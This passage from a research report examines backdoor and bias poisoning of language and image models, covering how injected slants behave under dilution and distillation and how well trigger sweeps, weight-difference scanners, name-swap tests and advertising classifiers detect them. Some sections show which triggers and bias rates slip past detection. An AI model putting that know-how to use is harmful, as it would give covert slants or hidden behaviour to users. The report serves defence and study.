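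The success rate also began to rise with far fewer poisoned examples in a larger model of the same family. A number of poisoned examples that had no effect on the small model gave a success rate of 58 percent on the larger one. An attacker who calibrated the attack on the wrong model could therefore miss the intended rate by more than 50 percentage points.

A bias may not behave like this. Lelle's experiments all used one labelling task, in which the model had to choose between two labels, whereas a summary can be slightly or heavily slanted. The rise was more gradual in Yan and colleagues' experiments, where the share of negative answers about Biden was already 26 percent with a twentieth of the poisoned examples, compared with 44.5 percent with the full number. An attacker might find an intermediate rate easier to reach with a political slant than with a false label, but the rate would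 still differ widely between topics.

Lelle varied the number of poisoned examples but not the length of training. Chaudhari and colleagues varied the length and found that shorter training made little difference to the bias rate. The models evidently picked up the bias early, so stopping training sooner wouldn't necessarily weaken it much.

### What happens to the rate afterwards

An outsider who places examples in a training set doesn't know what else the developer will put there. Yan and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding unslanted answers about Biden to the training data. The share of negative answers fell from 44.5 percent to 21.5 percent when there were as many of these as poisoned examples, and to 13.0 percent when there were twice as many.

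Naseh and colleagues mixed their 400 poisoned pictures into training sets of between 10,000 and 200,000 pictures. Even in the largest set, where the poisoned pictures made up 0.2 percent of the data, the bias rate stayed well above the clean model's.

They also continued training two poisoned models on up to 50,000 clean pictures. The bias rate fell as they used more pictures but stayed above the clean model's level. A developer who updates a model for unrelated reasons could therefore push the rate below what the attacker wanted. The attacker could allow for this by setting a higher rate at the start, but the bias would then be easier to notice if the update never came.

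Some planted behaviours survive dilution almost completely. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English and French language models deliberately given harmless triggers that make them switch language. The triggers still worked reliably after training on trillions of tokens, although the models were trained on each poisoned example only once. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) likewise found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. It tested attacks that produce gibberish or switch language, which are much easier to distinguish from normal behaviour than a slant is. A bias has to compete with ordinary answers on the same topic, which may be why clean examples about Biden weakened the bias so much.

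The rate can also rise without further action by the attacker. Developers often train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation. Chaudhari and colleagues distilled their poisoned models and measured how often the new models advertised the invented company Gibble. They tested a targeted attack, meant to affect only summaries of product reviews, and an untargeted one, meant to affect as many tasks as possible.

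| Attack and task | Poisoned model | Model trained on its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, product reviews | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Targeted, other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted, tasks used in distillation | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Untargeted, unseen tasks | 5.6% | 33.4% |

The increase from 69.4 to 76.9 percent isn't convincing by itself, because these are averages of three runs that varied by 7 to 10 points. But Chaudhari and colleagues also found an increase in every other targeted comparison with this kind of distillation. With a different pair of models, the rate rose from 55.6 to 74.6 percent. For an attack that added unwanted meat dishes to summaries of recipe reviews, it rose from 46.8 to 72.4 percent.

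The bias spread to unseen tasks in large part because most of the second model's training examples contained advertisements. In the untargeted attack, only 0.5 percent of the first model's training examples were poisoned. But the second model was trained on 5,000 of the first model's answers, and at a bias rate of 69.2 percent, about 3,460 of them contained an advertisement. These examples covered ten different tasks, so the second model could readily learn to include advertisements in any kind of answer.

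The second model's higher rate on the same task is harder to explain. Always choosing the most probable word may partly explain it, since a model that gives an advertisement a 70 percent probability would then always include one. But when Chaudhari and colleagues let both models choose at random, the second model's rate was still higher, at 62.0 percent compared with 57.4 percent for the first.

An attacker who had kept the first model at an intermediate bias rate would have no control over its distillation or the bias rate that results. The attacker may not even know that a company has distilled the model, and the company may be unaware that there is an attacker.

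### Stray outputs

Spillover can expose an attack because the promoted content is irrelevant to the request, as it was in Grok's replies about South Africa. In one of Chaudhari and colleagues' examples, the second model was asked whether someone with blood on their hands would want to wash it off. It correctly answered "True" and then recommended Gibble Lens, an invented app, for identifying germs. In another, both models found two numbers that add up to 53 and then promoted a spreadsheet program.

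Both examples came from the untargeted attack, which made no attempt at stealth. Targeted attacks spill over much less. Sun and colleagues found that the chosen item appeared in an average of 0.47 percent of answers on unrelated tasks, and never in more than 6.6 percent. They conclude that the attack is effectively invisible to standard evaluation.

A low spillover rate can still produce many stray outputs, because most requests have nothing to do with the attacker's target. Suppose a user sends 1,000 requests, and 10 of them ask for a poem. At Sun and colleagues' average rates, the item would appear in about 4 of the 10 poems and in about 5 of the other 990 answers. More than half of the mentions would be where the attacker didn't want them. Whether anyone noticed would depend on the item, since a stray "1997" is less surprising than a stray "Guatemala".

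The strongest evidence against this concern is that Chaudhari and colleagues found almost no spillover from their targeted advertisement. In their main experiments, the advertisement never appeared outside the target task, even on closely related tasks such as summarising film reviews. With another pair of models, the second model included it in 0.2 percent of its answers on other tasks. But they measured each rate on only 500 outputs, and finding no advertisements in a sample that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent, which is higher than Sun and colleagues' average.

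Yan and colleagues found very little spillover to similar topics. They tested nine other topics for each of three attacks. After the attack on OpenAI, negative answers about its competitor DeepMind rose from 6.2 to 11.5 percent, but with about 200 requests, a difference of that size could easily occur by chance among 27 comparisons. However, in all three attacks, the topic most similar to the target had the largest increase, which would happen only once in 729 times if every topic were equally likely to come first. Some of the spillover is therefore probably real, though small.

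The attacker can't fully choose what sets off the bias either. Lelle's trigger phrase cited one numbered internet standard. In the small Qwen model, citations of other standards in the same series worked almost as well, with an average success rate of 96 percent, compared with 17 percent for similar citations of other authorities. A small Llama model with the same training responded to almost anything that began with "per", the first word of the trigger phrase, which made the trigger more common than the attacker had planned.

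Spillover and the main rate may also be hard to adjust separately. When Naseh and colleagues used more poisoned pictures, the bias rate rose on prompts with both trigger words and, more slowly, on prompts with only one.

### How much of the rate is a choice?

Whether the bias rate can be set and held depends on who the attacker is. A company that slants its own model, or someone who releases an altered copy of an open one, can measure the rate before release and discard any version that misses the target. This lets them choose an average rate for a particular set of test requests. The rate users get will still differ if they ask other things, and it may change when somebody else retrains or distils the model.

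An outsider who plants examples in someone else's data usually has no such chance to check. This attacker can probably influence whether the bias is rare or common, since more poisoned examples generally raise the rate until it levels off. Aiming for 40 percent rather than 70 percent is much less realistic, because the same attack can produce rates that differ by tens of percentage points between models, topics and even repeated runs.

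These studies don't rule out that a determined outsider could set and hold an intermediate rate, because the researchers weren't trying to. Sun and colleagues define a successful attack as one whose rate on the target task approaches 100 percent. Most of the intermediate rates in these studies therefore come from attacks that fell short. Defenders have little reason to expect a real attack to settle at a moderate rate and stay there.

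Uneven rates give defenders a reason to count biased answers separately by both topic and type of request, such as factual questions and requests for an opinion. A result applies only to the version tested. Later clean training can weaken a bias enough for a small test to miss it, while still leaving an increase in biased answers that matters across many users.

Distillation can instead expose a bias that was hard to find in the original model. In the untargeted attack, a tester who read 20 of the original model's answers on unseen tasks would have found no advertisement about 32 percent of the time. With the model trained on its outputs, this would happen less than 0.1 percent of the time. A developer who finds an unexpected behavior in a small model should therefore also check the larger model that produced its training data.

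## Which tests find a bias that users miss?

Researchers disagree about how easily testers can find an injected slant. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank systematic ideological bias as the least concerning way to subvert a model, because evaluators can uncover it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive topics. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write negatively about one public figure, and they argue that a defender who doesn't already suspect that person is the target will miss the attack.

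### Why both can be right

Banerjee and Aarne consider a bias without a trigger, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, that affects a model's answers on many subjects. Evaluators know which subjects to ask about, and a few dozen answers are enough to reveal a large lift. Banerjee and Aarne think the main obstacle is that the US government lacks the staff and tests to do this. They add that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so the results can easily become politicised.

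The slant in Hughes and colleagues' models appears when the conversation is about Elon Musk. In the strongest attack on each of six models, between 55 and 100 percent of the answers that discussed Musk were negative. A tester who asked ten questions about Musk would probably see the slant, but one who sampled ordinary requests might never ask about him. If one request in 5,000 concerns a given person, there is about an 82 percent chance that a sample of 1,000 requests will include none about that person.

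The two accounts therefore describe different cases. Banerjee and Aarne classify a bias that needs a trigger as a backdoor, and they agree that backdoors can stay dormant during an evaluation. A political slant about one obscure senator can be harder to find than a commercial slant about the two largest phone makers.

The bias rate matters too, even for a tester who asks the right questions. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional attack in which a poisoned coding assistant adds security flaws to American software, at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code. In the story, nobody finds out for nine months. To catch such a small rise, a tester would need to know the normal rate very precisely.

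### Comparison with a trusted model

A tester who has a clean model can send it and the suspect model the same requests and look for differences, as Richter and colleagues did with toxicity scores. The tester doesn't need to guess the trigger, but will still miss a bias that none of the requests brings out.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the models' internal activity instead of their answers. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activity on about 10,000 ordinary requests. These requests are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then give both models new requests and measure how much their activity differs on each. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing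 something the copy didn't learn.

The gap is also larger than usual on requests that only resemble the trigger, so the method is useful to someone who doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten requests for every suspect model and ranked the groups by the size of the gap. They scored the top ten places in each ranking on a scale where 1 is the ideal order, with the most relevant groups first.

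One of their models favoured redistribution, but only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The ranking for this model scored 0.32, the lowest score among the four backdoors they trained, compared with 0.02 for a random order. The ranking for Qwen2.5, a Chinese model they tested for censorship of political topics, scored 0.49, compared with 0.01 for a random order.

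With these scores, a person reading the top ten groups would probably find a clue, mixed with irrelevant groups. The scores don't give a false-alarm rate, because even a clean model has a top ten. The method also works only if the pool contains a request close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the pool without knowing about the backdoors, but they specified a few groups close to the triggers themselves, reasoning that any large collection would contain such groups. That assumption is fair when the trigger is politics in general, but less so when it is a small company.

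This test measures the model's activity on the request instead of counting biased answers. Lowering the bias rate makes the bias harder to find by counting, but it wouldn't automatically help an attacker evade this test, though a weaker slant may leave a fainter trace in the activity.

### Swapping the name

Without a clean model, a tester can still make a comparison inside the suspect model by sending the same requests with a different name. If the bias rate is pₐ for one company and p_b for a similar one, the swap gap is pₐ − p_b. A tester who does have a clean model can subtract its gap, which removes any difference that ordinary training produced:

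(pₐ − p_b in the suspect model) − (pₐ − p_b in the clean model)

Comparing a model's answers about two similar companies can reveal a bias. When Yan, Yadav and colleagues poisoned a model against OpenAI, the gap between its rates of negative answers about OpenAI and about DeepMind grew from almost nothing to 60.5 percentage points. The two companies are so alike that a tester would have found this gap suspicious even without the clean model.

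Cho and colleagues made a similar comparison between social groups. They trained a Llama model on stories written by a model biased against Muslims. The Llama model's score for stereotyped answers about Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while its average for other religious groups fell by 3.0. The difference was much smaller for a bias in favour of men as leaders, where the score rose by 16.0 points for men and 8.4 for the other gender groups.

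Swapping names works poorly if the bias also affects the name used for comparison. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to answer harmful requests when the user mentioned Joe Biden, and found that mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama could also trigger this behavior, up to 97 percent of the time. If a slant spread similarly, a tester who compared only politicians would see little difference between them. Including some unrelated names guards against this.

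The tester still has to think of the right name, but names are much easier to list than arbitrary phrases. Suppose a tester asks ten questions about each of 10,000 well-known people and brands, for a total of 100,000 outputs, and follows up on every name that gets at least four negative answers. If the clean rate is 5 percent for every name, about 10 names would reach four by chance. A poisoned name with a bias rate of 55 percent, the lowest among Hughes and colleagues' six models, would reach it about 90 percent of the time. Some people and companies do have bad reputations, so the follow-up would need a clean model for comparison or a careful reader.

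### Features nobody thought to list

A tester looking for bias in pictures may not know what to count. OpenBias, the detector that did poorly on injected biases in Cai and colleagues' tests, can miss a bias because it never proposes that bias as one to check, or because the model that checks the pictures can't recognise it.

*MineTheGap* (2025) describes a system that writes many variations of a caption and uses them to find what the pictures have in common. The system flagged captions for which OpenBias had found no bias. For a caption about a lioness walking in tall grass, OpenBias suggested checking the animal, its colour and the height of the grass, but the model that inspects the pictures had difficulty answering those questions. Across 200 prompts that the newer system picked, OpenBias proposed only 19 different biases. These comparisons favour the newer system because it picked the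 examples using its own score.

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) presents a program that searches for prompts that produce biased results, so nobody has to list them by hand. The program is also meant for auditing a model after someone has tried to remove its biases. Spillover should help this search too, as it helps a search for trigger words.

None of this shows whether a bias was injected or came from ordinary training data. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) measures bias in many public models, including ones adapted for photorealism, animation and art, so its results can partly substitute for a clean copy of the suspect model. A suspect model that differs sharply from others of its type deserves a closer look. But the paper covers a small share of the roughly 56,240 image models then listed on Hugging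 Face, a site where people share models, and a difference is weak evidence of an injected bias because people adapt models to make them different.

### Classifiers for covert advertising

To detect product promotion, a tester can use a classifier trained to recognise advertising in a chatbot's answer. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested seven such classifiers in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. The training data were answers from AI search engines, some with advertisements that language models had inserted. The test used new advertisements, both overt and covert. A covert advertisement might mention a product as one option among several.

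The table shows four of the classifiers. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column is for covert advertisements that give rational reasons and were written by newer language models.

| Classifier | False alarms | Familiar advertisements found | Covert advertisements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labels each word | 0.2% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
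| MPNet, judges pairs of sentences | 0.3% | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | 5.3% | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| Support-vector machine | 40% | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The change of style hardly affected the best classifier. The random forest and the support-vector machine are simple enough to run on a phone, as an advertisement blocker would have to, but they missed about half of the covert advertisements. Advertisements that users are likely to miss are thus also harder for most of these programs to detect.

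Almost a third of the test answers contained advertisements. If only one answer in 1,000 did, then in 100,000 answers the best classifier would find about 99 of the 100 advertisements and raise about 220 false alarms. Those false alarms would annoy a user whose blocker removed harmless sentences, but they matter less to someone testing a model, because they should be spread over many products, whereas an injected bias keeps promoting the same one. The ModernBERT classifier also marks the product's name, though less reliably than it detects the advertisement, so a tester could count how often each name appears.

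These results may not carry over fully to a poisoned model. Heineking and colleagues' advertisements were added to finished answers, and a classifier may partly detect where they were inserted. A poisoned model writes the whole answer itself and might put one brand first in a list, without any promotional wording to detect.

### Searching for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues released about 800 poisoned models so that others could test detectors on them. They assume the tester has the model's weights (its internal numbers) and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have a clean copy or know the trigger.

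The most successful method tested was a simple sweep, which added each of about 24,000 random words and word fragments to about 150 requests and ranked them by how often the behaviour appeared. The candidates always included the true trigger, which ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17. Three other, more sophisticated methods, which try to construct a trigger mathematically, never found it.

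The sweep takes about 3.6 million outputs per model, but it would still work at a moderate bias rate. If each harmless word produced a negative answer 2 percent of the time, the highest measured rate among 24,000 of them would be around 8 percent by chance. A trigger with a bias rate of 20 percent would almost certainly rank first.

The main problem was that other strings also happened to produce the same behaviour. In one model, 97 percent of the random candidates did, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. This was mostly a problem for attacks on safety behaviour, where many odd inputs can disrupt a model. Hughes and colleagues found that they could remove most of the false candidates and keep nearly all the true triggers by also measuring how strongly each candidate affects the link between the weights and the behaviour.

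In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that doesn't need to know the injected behaviour. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out recurring strings and tests each for signs that it is a trigger. When a trigger is present, the model pays attention to it almost independently of the rest of the request, and the model's output becomes much less varied. The scanner also uses the fact that a damaged or partial trigger often still works.

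AI News, a trade publication, reported that a backdoor scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detection rate of 36 out of 41 for what appears to be the same scanner. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on a harder task, in which the trigger made models write many kinds of insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

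An injected bias resembles the harder task. Negative answers about a politician can be as varied as ordinary ones, so the loss of variety may be slight, particularly if only some of the answers are negative. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation. The scanner also can't find a slant that isn't in the weights, such as one caused by the instructions that companies planted in the memory of AI assistants.

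Khilar's own method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the suspect, then calculates how strongly the changes act on each word or fragment in the vocabulary. This score is almost useless by itself, because two unrelated clean models adapted from the same original give very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with the scores of the same word in several clean models:

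z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

In two small models, the word with the highest z-score was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. A related test for whether a model is poisoned flagged none of 6 clean models. The tester needs the original model and about five clean adaptations of it. The triggers were invented phrases that made the model agree with a user's mistakes, and Khilar notes that the method works least well for common words. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would find triggers most users would encounter, such as a politician's name or "laptop".

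A trigger defined by its meaning is even harder to recover. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the hidden behaviour. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Why ability tests are no substitute

Cho and colleagues checked whether poisoning would show up in tests of general ability, using ARC (school science questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks). They report that no score changed by more than 0.12 percentage points, but the models' free-form answers became much more biased. GPT-4o judged 18.8 percent of the original Llama model's answers to be biased against poor people, and training on the biased stories raised that share by 61.6 points. The increases were 49.6 points for race and 26.4 for religion.

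The reported benchmark changes may not be in percentage points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each is worth almost 0.08 percentage points, but some of the reported changes are only 0.03 or 0.05. The figures might be averages over repeated runs. If they are proportions, the Llama model lost 12 percentage points on ARC, which a developer would notice. The benchmark scores also come from an earlier stage of training than the free-form answers.

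In Das and colleagues' experiments, the attack with the strongest negative slant left the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, unchanged at 46 percent. Even a large drop would show only that something had changed, since harmless training can also lower a score.

Hughes and colleagues found a partial exception in TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Its scores differed from those of a matching clean model by up to 10 percent, while average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 percent. In models with a negative slant, the TruthfulQA score went up, so a developer who looked only for drops would have missed the change. They suggest that an unusual TruthfulQA score could flag tampering, but they measured the change against a clean model with the same training, which their imagined tester doesn't have.

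A developer can also screen the training data. Cho and colleagues' stories contained no reference to the group in question, so reading them would not help. Instead, the researchers checked whether a model found the stories more probable after being told the stereotype. For each training example, they calculated

w = ln(probability of the text, given the stereotype) − ln(probability of the text without it)

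They compared the stereotype's average w with the averages for 20 harmless statements of the same form, such as one calling volcanoes powerful and unpredictable. They flagged the data if the stereotype's average was more than three standard deviations above the others.

This test caught 15 of 24 biased datasets and flagged none of the 12 neutral ones. It did best on the biases that models had picked up most strongly, catching 6 of 6 datasets for religion but 1 of 6 for gender. Like the swap test, it requires the developer to suspect a particular bias already, because they have to write down the stereotype first.

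### Removing a bias without finding it

A defender could skip detection and treat every downloaded model as if it were poisoned. Das and colleagues tested two such defences on a Llama model with slants about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. A language model rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the original model averaged 0.13.

The first defence, CROW, retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from one layer to the next, because triggers tend to cause abrupt changes. It weakened four of the five attacks, whose averages fell from between 0.21 and 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.19. But the strongest attack, based on Yan, Yadav and colleagues' method, averaged just under 0.4 both before and after the defence.

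CROW also damaged the model. MMLU scores fell from the original 46 percent to averages between 29 and 40 percent, on an exam where random guessing scores 25 percent. Models that the attack had tried to make more positive sometimes ended up more negative than the original. In one case, the negativity of answers about abortion rose from 0.15 to 0.36. A defender who applied CROW to a clean model as a precaution could therefore make it much less capable with no benefit, and might even introduce a slant.

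The second defence, CleanGen, runs a reference model alongside the suspect model. When the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the reference model does, CleanGen uses the reference model's word instead. Average negativity fell to 0.13 or 0.14 for every attack, and MMLU scores stayed at about 46 percent. But the defender has to keep two models in memory, which doubles the computing overhead.

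The result is impressive, but the reference was the same model before poisoning, and a defender who had that model could use it instead of the poisoned one. With a different reference, CleanGen would also replace words where two unpoisoned models differ, and it would introduce any bias the reference has. CleanGen may be more useful as a test, since a record of the replaced words would show on which subjects the suspect model differs from the reference.

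### Weak attacks and false alarms

Detection rates depend on which attacks researchers test. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first ran three detectors on a standard set of 140 models, half of them poisoned. The detectors caught 69 to 81 percent of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 0 to 17 percent of the clean ones. The researchers then varied how intensely the models had learned the attack. In 12 of 18 comparisons, both more intense and less intense training than usual made the attack harder to detect. On one dataset, a detector's success rate fell from 100 percent to 0.

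Hughes and colleagues responded to this criticism by including three poison fractions in their collection, though most of their models have the highest. The attacks also varied widely in how well they worked. For a general negative slant, the strongest attack produced a bias rate of 85 percent in one model and 5 percent in another. A collection like this could show how detection changes with the bias rate, which matters most for the argument about moderate rates. So far, the main finding is that the sweep recovers the trigger wherever the attack works well.

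False-alarm rates are even less certain, because researchers have tested so few clean models. A test that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. For Khilar's 6 models, the limit is about 39 percent.

Even a low false-positive rate matters when poisoned models are rare. Suppose a site screens 10,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned, with a scanner that catches 88 percent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. It would flag about 9 poisoned models and 500 clean ones. The site could not reasonably ban them all, but if the scanner identifies a suspected trigger, a tester can easily check each flagged model by sending a few dozen requests with and without the trigger and counting the biased answers.
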